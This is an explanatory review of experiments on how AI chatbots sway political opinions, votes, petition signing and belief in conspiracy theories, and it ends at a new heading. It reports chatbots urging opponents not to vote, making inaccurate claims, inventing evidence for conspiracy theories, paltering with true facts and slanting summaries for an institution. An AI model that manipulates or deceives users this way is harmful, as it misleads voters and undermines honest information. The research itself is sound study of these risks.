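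Noticing a bias unaided seems to help less. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants in the United States talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without being told which. Democrats who talked with the conservative model increased their support for conservative positions compared with those who talked with the neutral one. According to PsyPost, about half of the people who talked with a biased model recognised the bias when asked afterwards, and their views had shifted as much as those of the people who didn't. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, since the people who noticed may have had more forceful conversations. Still, it gives little support to the idea that users who spot a slant will resist it.

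### Which chatbot do people choose?

Given a choice between two partisan chatbots, most people take the one on their own side. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, 293 US adults chose one of the two fact-checkers and used it to check eight political headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot.

Participants saw no labels such as "liberal" or "conservative", only examples of the outlets each bot would search. Moderates, and the conservatives who chose the left bot, may have been choosing The Guardian over Breitbart more than left over right. More importantly, there was no balanced option, so the experiment shows that people prefer their own side's chatbot to their opponents' but doesn't show whether they prefer it to a neutral one.

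Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which He and colleagues cite, comes closer to answering that question. X users can ask either Grok or the more neutral Perplexity to check a post, and Republicans tend to choose Grok. Users made these choices in practice, but Grok is also X's own chatbot, and the study did not assign the options at random. A better test would offer people a left, a right and a balanced chatbot for several weeks and record which ones they returned to.

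In the study by He and colleagues, people who chose a partisan fact-checker still learned from its correct verdicts. Trust in true headlines rose by about one point on a five-point scale when either bot correctly confirmed them, and trust in false headlines fell by about 0.8 points when the bot correctly rejected them. In the first experiment, where 412 people used both bots, the bot's perceived politics made little difference. The main exception was that people less readily accepted true headlines favouring the other side when the bot seemed politically distant from them.

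The left bot and the right bot both had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so they shared some sources despite their politics. A commercial partisan chatbot doesn't have to do this. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about a point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The left bot was right about 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right bot about 80% to 86%. People who choose a less accurate chatbot because it shares their politics will tend to believe more of its mistakes.

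Political attacks on chatbots could also reduce the use of shared ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that after the stronger warning in their experiment, people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their own opinions fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations, although the warning was mainly about ChatGPT.

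## How far can one conversation move a voter?

Some of the experiments above suggest that a slanted chatbot can shift people's views even when they notice the slant. Those experiments tested views on policies, economic beliefs and headlines, not candidates in a real election. The main evidence on candidates comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

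### What the participants did

In the US experiment, 2,306 people from two paid survey panels took part between 22 August and 5 September 2024. They used 0 to 100 scales to rate their likelihood of voting and their preference between Kamala Harris (0 meant strongly for her) and Donald Trump (100 meant strongly for him). Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and half picked a personal quality such as integrity. They wrote a few sentences about their choice, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump.

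The chatbot's system prompt included the participant's ratings and instructions to be respectful and fact-based, to win the participant over to its candidate, and to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely to. The chatbot could also search the web. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the main questions again.

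In the candidate experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to the Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the Trump chatbot. Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so the main result is a gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions. If both groups start at 50 and finish at 48.5 and 51.5, the gap is three points, but each group has moved only 1.5.

The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and compared the Liberal Mark Carney with the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. The Polish experiment had 2,118 participants and compared Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, with the conservative Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, all conversations were about policy, and the chatbots did not discourage anyone from voting. Some participants got a restricted chatbot, such as one told not to use facts. The table gives the results for the standard chatbot, with the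 95% margin of error in brackets.

| Election | Gap in preference, 0 to 100 scale | Gap in vote intention, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each ten-point effect in Canada and Poland combines two shifts of about five points. The Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points toward Carney, and the Poilievre chatbot moved people 5.2 points toward Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved people 5.2 points toward its candidate. These one-way figures are less reliable than the ten-point effects because they come from comparing people with their own earlier answers, not with a control group.

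The regression results for the US imply a gap of about 3.8 points when people discussed policy and 1.9 points when they discussed a candidate's character. Across the elections, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already supported that candidate.

### The ballot measure

The Massachusetts experiment ran in the week before the November 2024 election and concerned Question 4, a ballot measure to legalise and regulate some psychedelic substances. The 501 participants rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues divided them into three groups, each with its own comparison.

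Strong opponents, who started below 20, talked either to a chatbot that argued for a yes vote or to a control chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Those who heard the case for yes ended 14.8 points more supportive than the control group. Strong supporters, who started above 80, talked either to the control chatbot or to one that argued for a no vote, which lowered their support by 5.6 points. Everyone in between heard the case for yes or the case for no, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart.

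The 22.7-point figure is again the gap between two opposed chatbots. The 14.8-point figure is a cleaner measure of one chatbot's effect because it comes from a comparison with a true control group, but it is based on only 99 people, and the margin of error puts the effect anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Even 6 points is larger than the gap for the presidential race.

The effect also spread to a related opinion. In the middle group, people who had heard the case for yes were afterwards 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than those who had heard the case for no. Their views on cannabis did not differ significantly, presumably because they had already made up their minds about it.

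### From a rating to a vote

One of the paper's referees at *Nature* pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. Other referees asked what the middle of the scale means. A person at 50 may like both candidates, dislike both or not care. Because the scale measures support for one candidate relative to the other, it also cannot show whether a person who moved toward Harris came to like her more or Trump less.

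In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues asked people whom they would vote for if the election were that day, and let them choose a third candidate or not voting. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who talked to the Trump chatbot. If people voted as they said they would, Harris would gain about 21 votes and Trump about 14 for every 1,000 people who talked to that candidate's chatbot. Lin and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis for the US, but they had for Canada and Poland, where the effects were larger.

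The Polish results show how a voter's preference can shift without changing their vote. Poland elects its president in two rounds, and the first round had several other candidates. Someone could move from Nawrocki toward Trzaskowski on the scale and still plan to vote for neither. When the researchers asked about a runoff between the two men, the gaps in vote intention grew from 9.5 to 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and from 6.3 to 13.3 for Nawrocki.

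A chatbot can also gain votes for a candidate by getting more of that candidate's supporters to turn out. In the US, Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher afterwards, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated theirs 2.6 points higher. More than half of participants had already put their likelihood at 100, the maximum, so most of the increase came from the rest. The chatbots also tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, in some cases by telling them that a single vote makes no difference or that abstaining can be a form of protest, but neither party's supporters became measurably less likely to vote.

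These are all stated intentions. Nobody checked whether participants voted. The researchers told them before the vote what the chatbots had been trying to do, so that the study would not affect the election result.

### Why the presidential race in the US moved less

The US gap was less than a third the size of the Canadian and Polish gaps. Part of the difference arises because half of the US conversations were about character. But the gap was only 3.8 points for policy conversations alone, so the conversations about character cannot explain most of the difference.

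Lin and colleagues suggest three other reasons. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so eight more minutes of argument added little. The US race was between two parties, while Canada and Poland have several, which may leave more voters there open to changing their minds. And the American chatbots may have been less persuasive because they had to persuade a candidate's opponents both to prefer that candidate and to stay at home. The researchers had expected this combination to be as effective as possible, but dropped it from the later experiments because they came to suspect the opposite.

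The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because all three factors differ between the US and the other two countries. The Massachusetts results support the first explanation. Americans' views shifted a lot on a question most of them had probably heard little about, so nationality alone does not explain the small effect in the presidential race. A referee also raised polarisation, and many US participants did start at 0 or 100. A person at 100 has no room to move further toward Trump, which lowers the Trump chatbot's measured effect.

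If prior exposure is the main reason, chatbots will have their greatest effect in little-covered contests such as judicial races and ballot measures.

### What remained a month later

Lin and colleagues contacted the US participants again between 4 October and 2 November, on average 41 days after the conversation, and 84% of them answered. News reports commonly state that about a third of the effect remained, a figure that comes from an indirect calculation.

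The researchers measured how closely each person's change in preference from the start to the follow-up tracked their change right after the conversation, and found a value of 0.34. Someone who had moved ten points by the end of the conversation was still, on average, about 3.4 points from where they began. If everyone who did not return for the follow-up had gone back to their original opinion, the figure would be 0.25.

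The simpler test compares the two groups again at the follow-up. People who had talked to the Trump chatbot were still more favourable to Trump than people who had talked to the Harris chatbot, by about three quarters of a point, or 26% of the original gap. That difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily account for it. The effect on intention to vote for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, nearly as large as at first and barely significant, while the effect on intention to vote for Trump had disappeared.

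Lin and colleagues defend the indirect method with simulations. They created artificial data in which part of the effect always lasted. The simple comparison detected it in 41% of the scenarios and the indirect method in 85%, so the simple comparison could easily have missed a real effect. But they acknowledge that the indirect method is correlational. People's ratings also change because they have just spent ten minutes thinking about the election, and the calculation includes whatever part of those changes lasts. The researchers think other causes are unlikely to matter much, because so little time passed between the first two ratings.

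Some of the effect probably lasted, but how much is uncertain. The follow-up covered only the US presidential race, where the effect was smallest. Nobody measured whether the five-point shifts in Canada and Poland lasted a month.

### Would people answer this way outside a survey?

The participants were paid, had signed up for survey panels, and had agreed to talk to an AI. One referee argued that such people may be more open to new arguments than distracted or cynical voters. In response, the revised paper acknowledges that people who choose to take part in studies of AI may show larger effects than those who don't. Its exploratory analyses are consistent with this, since people who trusted AI more moved further and people more involved in politics moved less.

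Dropping out is less of a concern. Of 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions, 151 did not finish the study, and they were no more likely to have used one chatbot than the other.

Accounts differ on what participants knew about the chatbot's purpose. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) states that they knew it would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told US participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact, and explained the instruction to persuade only in the debriefing. Participants could surely tell within a message or two which candidate the chatbot was promoting, but that is different from knowing beforehand. If people trusted the chatbot because they believed it was neutral, a campaign chatbot that is honestly labeled should persuade people less, much as ChatGPT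 did after DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people of bias.

Participants may also have answered to please the researchers. They had rated the candidates minutes before hearing a case for one of them, so they could guess how the researchers expected their ratings to change. The standard comparison does not rule this out, because people who want to please would move toward Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot and toward Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one.

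The restricted chatbots offer a partial test of whether participants were just giving the answers they thought were expected. A chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence still argued just as openly for its candidate, so participants who wanted to please had the same cue. But the gap fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. A wish to please could explain the gap that remained, but hardly the part that disappeared. In the US, people's feelings toward Democrats and Republicans also did not depend on which chatbot they had talked to. Participants trying to give the expected answers might have changed those too.

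The referees' other main worry was the number of statistical tests. With dozens of outcomes and subgroups, some results will look significant by chance. The authors first replied that they had preregistered their main tests, then added a correction when a referee insisted. The correction changed one conclusion, about whether strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure differed in how far they moved, and the authors removed their sentence speculating about that difference.

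### Compared with advertising and canvassing

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two referees of the paper it discusses, puts the US effect at two to three points and describes it as larger than the average effect of political advertising. It cites Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), who tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found small effects whatever the message, the sender or the viewer's party. Citing Kalla and Broockman (2018), it gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of advertising's effect on votes.

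The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage over advertising. An advertising experiment usually compares people who saw an advertisement with people who did not, while the 2.9-point US figure is the gap between two opposed chatbots. If each contributed equally, one chatbot moved people by about 1.5 points. The one-way changes in vote intention, 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, are still higher than the estimate for advertising, but not by much. A conversation also takes about eight minutes, while a television advertisement often takes thirty seconds. After a referee suggested that chatbots might persuade people less in a real campaign, the researchers added that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential race.

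In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters five points on the scale in one direction, and vote intentions shifted by similar amounts. That is several times what one would expect from these studies of American advertising. But American voters may be harder to move in presidential races, so a fair test would compare an advertisement with a chatbot in the same experiment, using Canadian or Polish voters.

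Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on contact from real campaigns, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their main result was a best estimate of zero effect on which candidate people chose in US general elections. This estimate is not directly comparable with the results from Lin and colleagues, because canvassers have to find people at home and people may throw leaflets away unread, whereas the chatbot results cover only people who agreed to talk to an AI and finished the study. Coppock and colleagues also made sure that people saw the advertisements, so their study is the closer comparison.

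Personal conversation can have an effect above that zero when the subject is an issue rather than a candidate. In his reply to the referees, Rand cites other work by Kalla and Broockman in which canvassers' conversations with voters produced large and lasting reductions in prejudice. The chatbots' effects followed a similar pattern within the United States, where they were large for psychedelics and small for Trump and Harris.

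### Is it the conversation, and does the model matter?

Lin and colleagues did not compare chatbots with human persuaders or written leaflets, so their experiments cannot show whether a chatbot persuades better than either. Rand cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that AI can outperform people at persuasion. He also cites working papers in which labelling the source as human or as AI made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds. If those results hold, the persuasiveness of chatbots does not come from people thinking machines are more objective.

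One of the Polish conditions comes close to testing written messages. Some chatbots had instructions to acknowledge each message briefly, then make a generic case for the candidate, ignoring what the participant believed. The gap was about 8.4 points, compared with 9.9 for the standard chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving everyone much the same message in three instalments may therefore have most of the effect of a real conversation. But the estimate is imprecise, and ignoring the participant could reduce the effect by as much as six points.

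Another referee objection was that the researchers' careful prompt was unlike anything a campaign would write. In Poland, the researchers also tested a prompt that left out the advice on how to persuade and mostly just told the chatbot to do it. This version was about as persuasive as the standard one and used much the same methods, but with less storytelling. Building a persuasive chatbot apparently doesn't take much skill.

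Participants in Canada talked to a version of GPT, DeepSeek or Llama, and those in Poland talked to GPT or DeepSeek. Rand describes the results as robust across models because none was significantly more persuasive than another. This is a weak finding because, with a few hundred people per model, the margin of error on each comparison was about plus or minus six points. One model could have been 50% more persuasive than another without the experiment detecting it.

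A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* at the same time, did find differences between models. Vargiu and Nai report that it compared 19 models on 707 political issues, and that persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Further training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect, making some models up to 50% more persuasive. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies with far more capable ones. If persuasion has kept rising with computing power, the results from 2024 and 2025 understate how persuasive a current model could be, but probably not by a large multiple, because each extra point requires much more computing power.

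### Less accurate on the right

Lin and colleagues had another AI system, Perplexity's Sonar, check the chatbots' statements against the web and score them from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. In the US experiment, the Trump chatbot's statements averaged 22.5 points lower than the Harris chatbot's. The regression results imply that the gap shrank from about 35 points in the opening message to about 9 in the last.

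The researchers also gave the opening messages of 400 participants to 12 other models, and all 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump, by 49 points on average. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate were also less accurate, but only by about 2 and 6 points. On psychedelics, the chatbots arguing yes and no were equally accurate, with a median score of 90 overall.

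However, a low score does not always mean a statement is false. The checker gave 20 to a pro-Trump argument that school choice introduces competition that can improve schools, partly because it left out the criticism that such policies take money from public schools. A pro-Harris passage praising her honesty scored 0 because the checker rated it subjective and heavily biased. An advocate's argument is one-sided by design, so the scores mix inaccuracy with omission. A referee asked whether a claim that Trump is competent can be fact-checked at all. Rand answered that such claims rest on factual claims that are inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such".

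The checker might also lean left, as many models do. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles, where its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. They also showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and the average reader agreed with every one. This is good evidence against a large partisan bias, but weaker evidence that the gap is really 22.5 points, because readers saw the checker's explanation before judging each verdict and were not asked to score the statements independently.

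The errors do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. The Trump chatbot was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than the Harris chatbot, and conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But the researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy, so they cannot tell how persuasive a chatbot built to lie would be.

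## What makes these explanations persuasive, and are they accurate?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported three experiments in the UK and appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Unlike Lin and colleagues, the researchers told a chatbot to make things up. They also varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, and the usual figure of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once.

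Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), explained the rating, and talked with one of 19 models that argued for the statement. There were 707 statements, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as housing, immigration and healthcare. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The results therefore measure the effect of one chatbot, whereas the candidate experiments measured the gap between two opposed ones.

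The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points toward its position. These are points on the rating scale, although Hackenburg and colleagues call them "percentage points".

### What raised persuasion, and by how much

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| Further training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
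| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence, instead of no particular strategy | 2.3 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Size made no reliable difference among commercial models, whose post-training differs by company. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version, which is the same size, by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

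The researchers also tried their own post-training. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations made it hardly any more persuasive. They had more success training a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build an effective persuader and avoid the big companies' safeguards.

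According to the paper's summary, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. On average, though, choosing among drafts increased the open models' effect by about a third (2.3 points on top of 7.3) and the commercial models' effect by about 6%.

Personalisation mattered least. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also age, gender, party and other details, but the gain never exceeded one point. This is somewhat reassuring about political microtargeting, though a chatbot might remember much more from a year of conversations than these short profiles contained.

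The researchers compared eight approaches to prompting, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, pointing out that others agree, and drawing out the person's views before arguing. Relying on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot given no particular strategy, which is the 27% gain given in the paper's summary. Moral appeals and drawing out views first did worse than no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these two approaches may still work for human canvassers, since people may not believe that a chatbot empathises with them.

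Conversation itself also helped in the *Science* experiments. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with it, which moved people 2.9 points more. However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports other experiments in which neither conversation nor customised messages did better than a single basic argument.

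### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think *information density* explains much of this pattern. They use the term for the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, such as "Hospital waiting lists grew by 5% last year."

The approaches that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. When told to use evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all versions of the experiments, and for 75% among the commercial models. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot lost much of its effect when it was barred from using facts.

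But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change many other things about a reply. In the open models, choosing among drafts added only about one claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that explains about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained, so the chosen replies must have been better in some other way.

In later experiments that tested the idea more directly, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change British participants' minds by text (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the models moved participants' views 4.6 points further. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

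The researchers then made some of the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models lost their whole advantage over debaters who had by then practised against the AI. Participants also rated the restricted models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. The limits changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so this test still doesn't isolate the effect of claims. But the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words was.

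Each further claim probably adds less than the one before. In the debater experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add about as much as going from 20 to 40. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used the evidence-based approach with a newer OpenAI model in July 2026. The model made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the average chatbot in the *Science* experiments. Opinions moved 12.6 points, which is more than the earlier average but far less than three times as much, even though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked 60 British policy issues on which people had already proved persuadable.

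Nobody yet knows why explanations with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Most of the effect fades, however much information the chatbot gives. In the first *Science* experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

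### How accurate were the claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim, 466,769 in total, from about 91,000 persuasive conversations in the *Science* experiments. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

To check the method, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 of the messages for accuracy. Their scores correlated at 0.84 with the AI's. All 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the AI's scores are reliable for the newer models, which had some of the lowest scores.

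The most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. The newer GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructions to use evidence reduced the newer model's accuracy further, from 78% of claims to 62%. With those instructions, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate. With other instructions, it made at most 8 accurate claims and about 2 inaccurate ones. Telling the chatbot to use evidence therefore gave people about twice as much accurate information and more than four times as much inaccurate information.

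The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions, training and personalisation. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. In these conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

A likely reason is that a chatbot that has to keep producing evidence runs out of well-documented facts and starts filling in details, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. The trade-off does not always hold. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. GPT-3.5 made fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later. In the later debater experiments, some models were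 more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so developers' choices seem to affect accuracy a good deal.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama to use fabricated information and another to use facts. The version told to fabricate was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so this is a weak test of whether false claims make a chatbot more persuasive.

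Comparing all the versions provides better evidence. Versions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that the errors were mostly a by-product of making so many claims.

People do not seem to penalise false claims. In the debater experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

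Falsehoods matter more to persuasion when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it remained about as good at talking people out of a theory, but its effect when arguing for one fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points.

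That drop was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was meant to promote. Even when it did as instructed, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. These results are compatible with the British ones. There is usually real evidence on both sides of a dispute over rent control or rail fares, so a chatbot can argue either side without inventing anything, but there is much less real evidence that the government controls people with aircraft trails.

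Making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell.

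### Misleading with true facts

The 4.6 points that remained under the truth rule show that a chatbot can mislead people without saying much that is false. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support.

Suppose a city cut its bus subsidy last year and passenger numbers fell by 10%. A chatbot arguing for the subsidy could report both facts accurately but leave out that passenger numbers had also fallen by 10% in each of the five years before. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would rate them all accurate, yet the user would still be misled about the subsidy. The AI checker in the *Science* experiments also scored claims one at a time, so an 81% accuracy rate shows little about whether the explanation as a whole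 was fair.

Phan and colleagues list several such techniques as forms of covert political bias, including quoting only the studies that support a position, dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits, and presenting the other side's most extreme supporters as typical.

A summary can favour one side without leaving facts out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. They then repeated the request, telling the model that it worked for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The models then moved the favourable facts earlier and softened the wording, for instance by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900", but they rarely dropped the unfavourable facts. For GPT-5.4, the change in wording was equivalent to about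 one fact in five going from neutral to favourable.

A model can easily include all the facts when there are only six. A chatbot explaining immigration policy draws on everything in its training and search results, so omission could play a much larger part. Giannouris and colleagues also did not test whether the slanted summaries changed readers' decisions.

What a chatbot leaves out matters especially for voters. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) writes that the democratic ideal of changing one's mind in response to a better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot built to persuade gives them only one position, even if each of its claims is accurate.

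### From opinions to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, whereas the experiments described so far measured what they thought. The researchers recruited 14,779 adults in the UK for two experiments and assigned each person one of several real petitions, on causes such as electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty. A chatbot tried to persuade most of them to sign, while a control group talked with one about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted only people who completed the signing process on a separate website, which required them to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

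The chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike the shifts on the opinion scale, these are actual percentage points. The second experiment used newer models, a partly different set of petitions and other strategies, so the higher figure does not show that any one of these changes made the chatbots more effective.

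The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other instructions, but they did not produce more signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies, including stirring emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and leading them through a series of small commitments. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest rise in signing, 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies produced the largest rise, 23.7 points.

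Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effects on support and on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Because these correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, they do not show that the people who signed were unmoved by the arguments. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a fairly strong correlation. The result for information is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

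The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition doesn't need more facts about it, but might never have got round to signing anything. Campaigners have long distinguished between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, and the same distinction seems to apply to chatbots.

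Facts can still help prompt action if they are about what the action achieves. In the last of the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would do. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. Every conversation with Claude used this approach, so a different approach might have raised more. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on their giving.

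### What opinion surveys miss

Most research on AI persuasion, including the *Science* experiments, measures only opinions. The petition results suggest that such studies can underestimate a chatbot's influence on people who already agree with it. A person whose support is 95 out of 100 both before and after the conversation looks unaffected, even if the conversation led them to sign. In the second petition experiment, average support rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, while the share of people who signed rose by almost 20 percentage points.

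Opinion studies can also overestimate influence. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. Claude, Grok and Gemini all made people believe the theories more, but none of them clearly increased the share of people willing to post in support. Arguing against the theories cut that share by 24 percentage points. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe.

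The ranking of methods may not carry over to elections either. A campaign that relied only on the *Science* results would fill its chatbot with evidence, which might win over opponents but do little to get supporters to the polls. Researchers also can't simply use petition signing instead of opinions as a measure of votes. Participants could sign right after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh and the chatbot had just asked them to. Most voters would have to act days or weeks later, in private, after hearing from the other side.

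## How much persuasion survives in ordinary use?

In most experiments, researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds and paid them to discuss politics with it. In ordinary use, a chatbot usually has no instruction to persuade anyone, and the user may never bring up politics. It could still influence users through ordinary answers that favor one side, or through arguments that an operator inserts into conversations about other subjects.

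### Influence without an instruction to persuade

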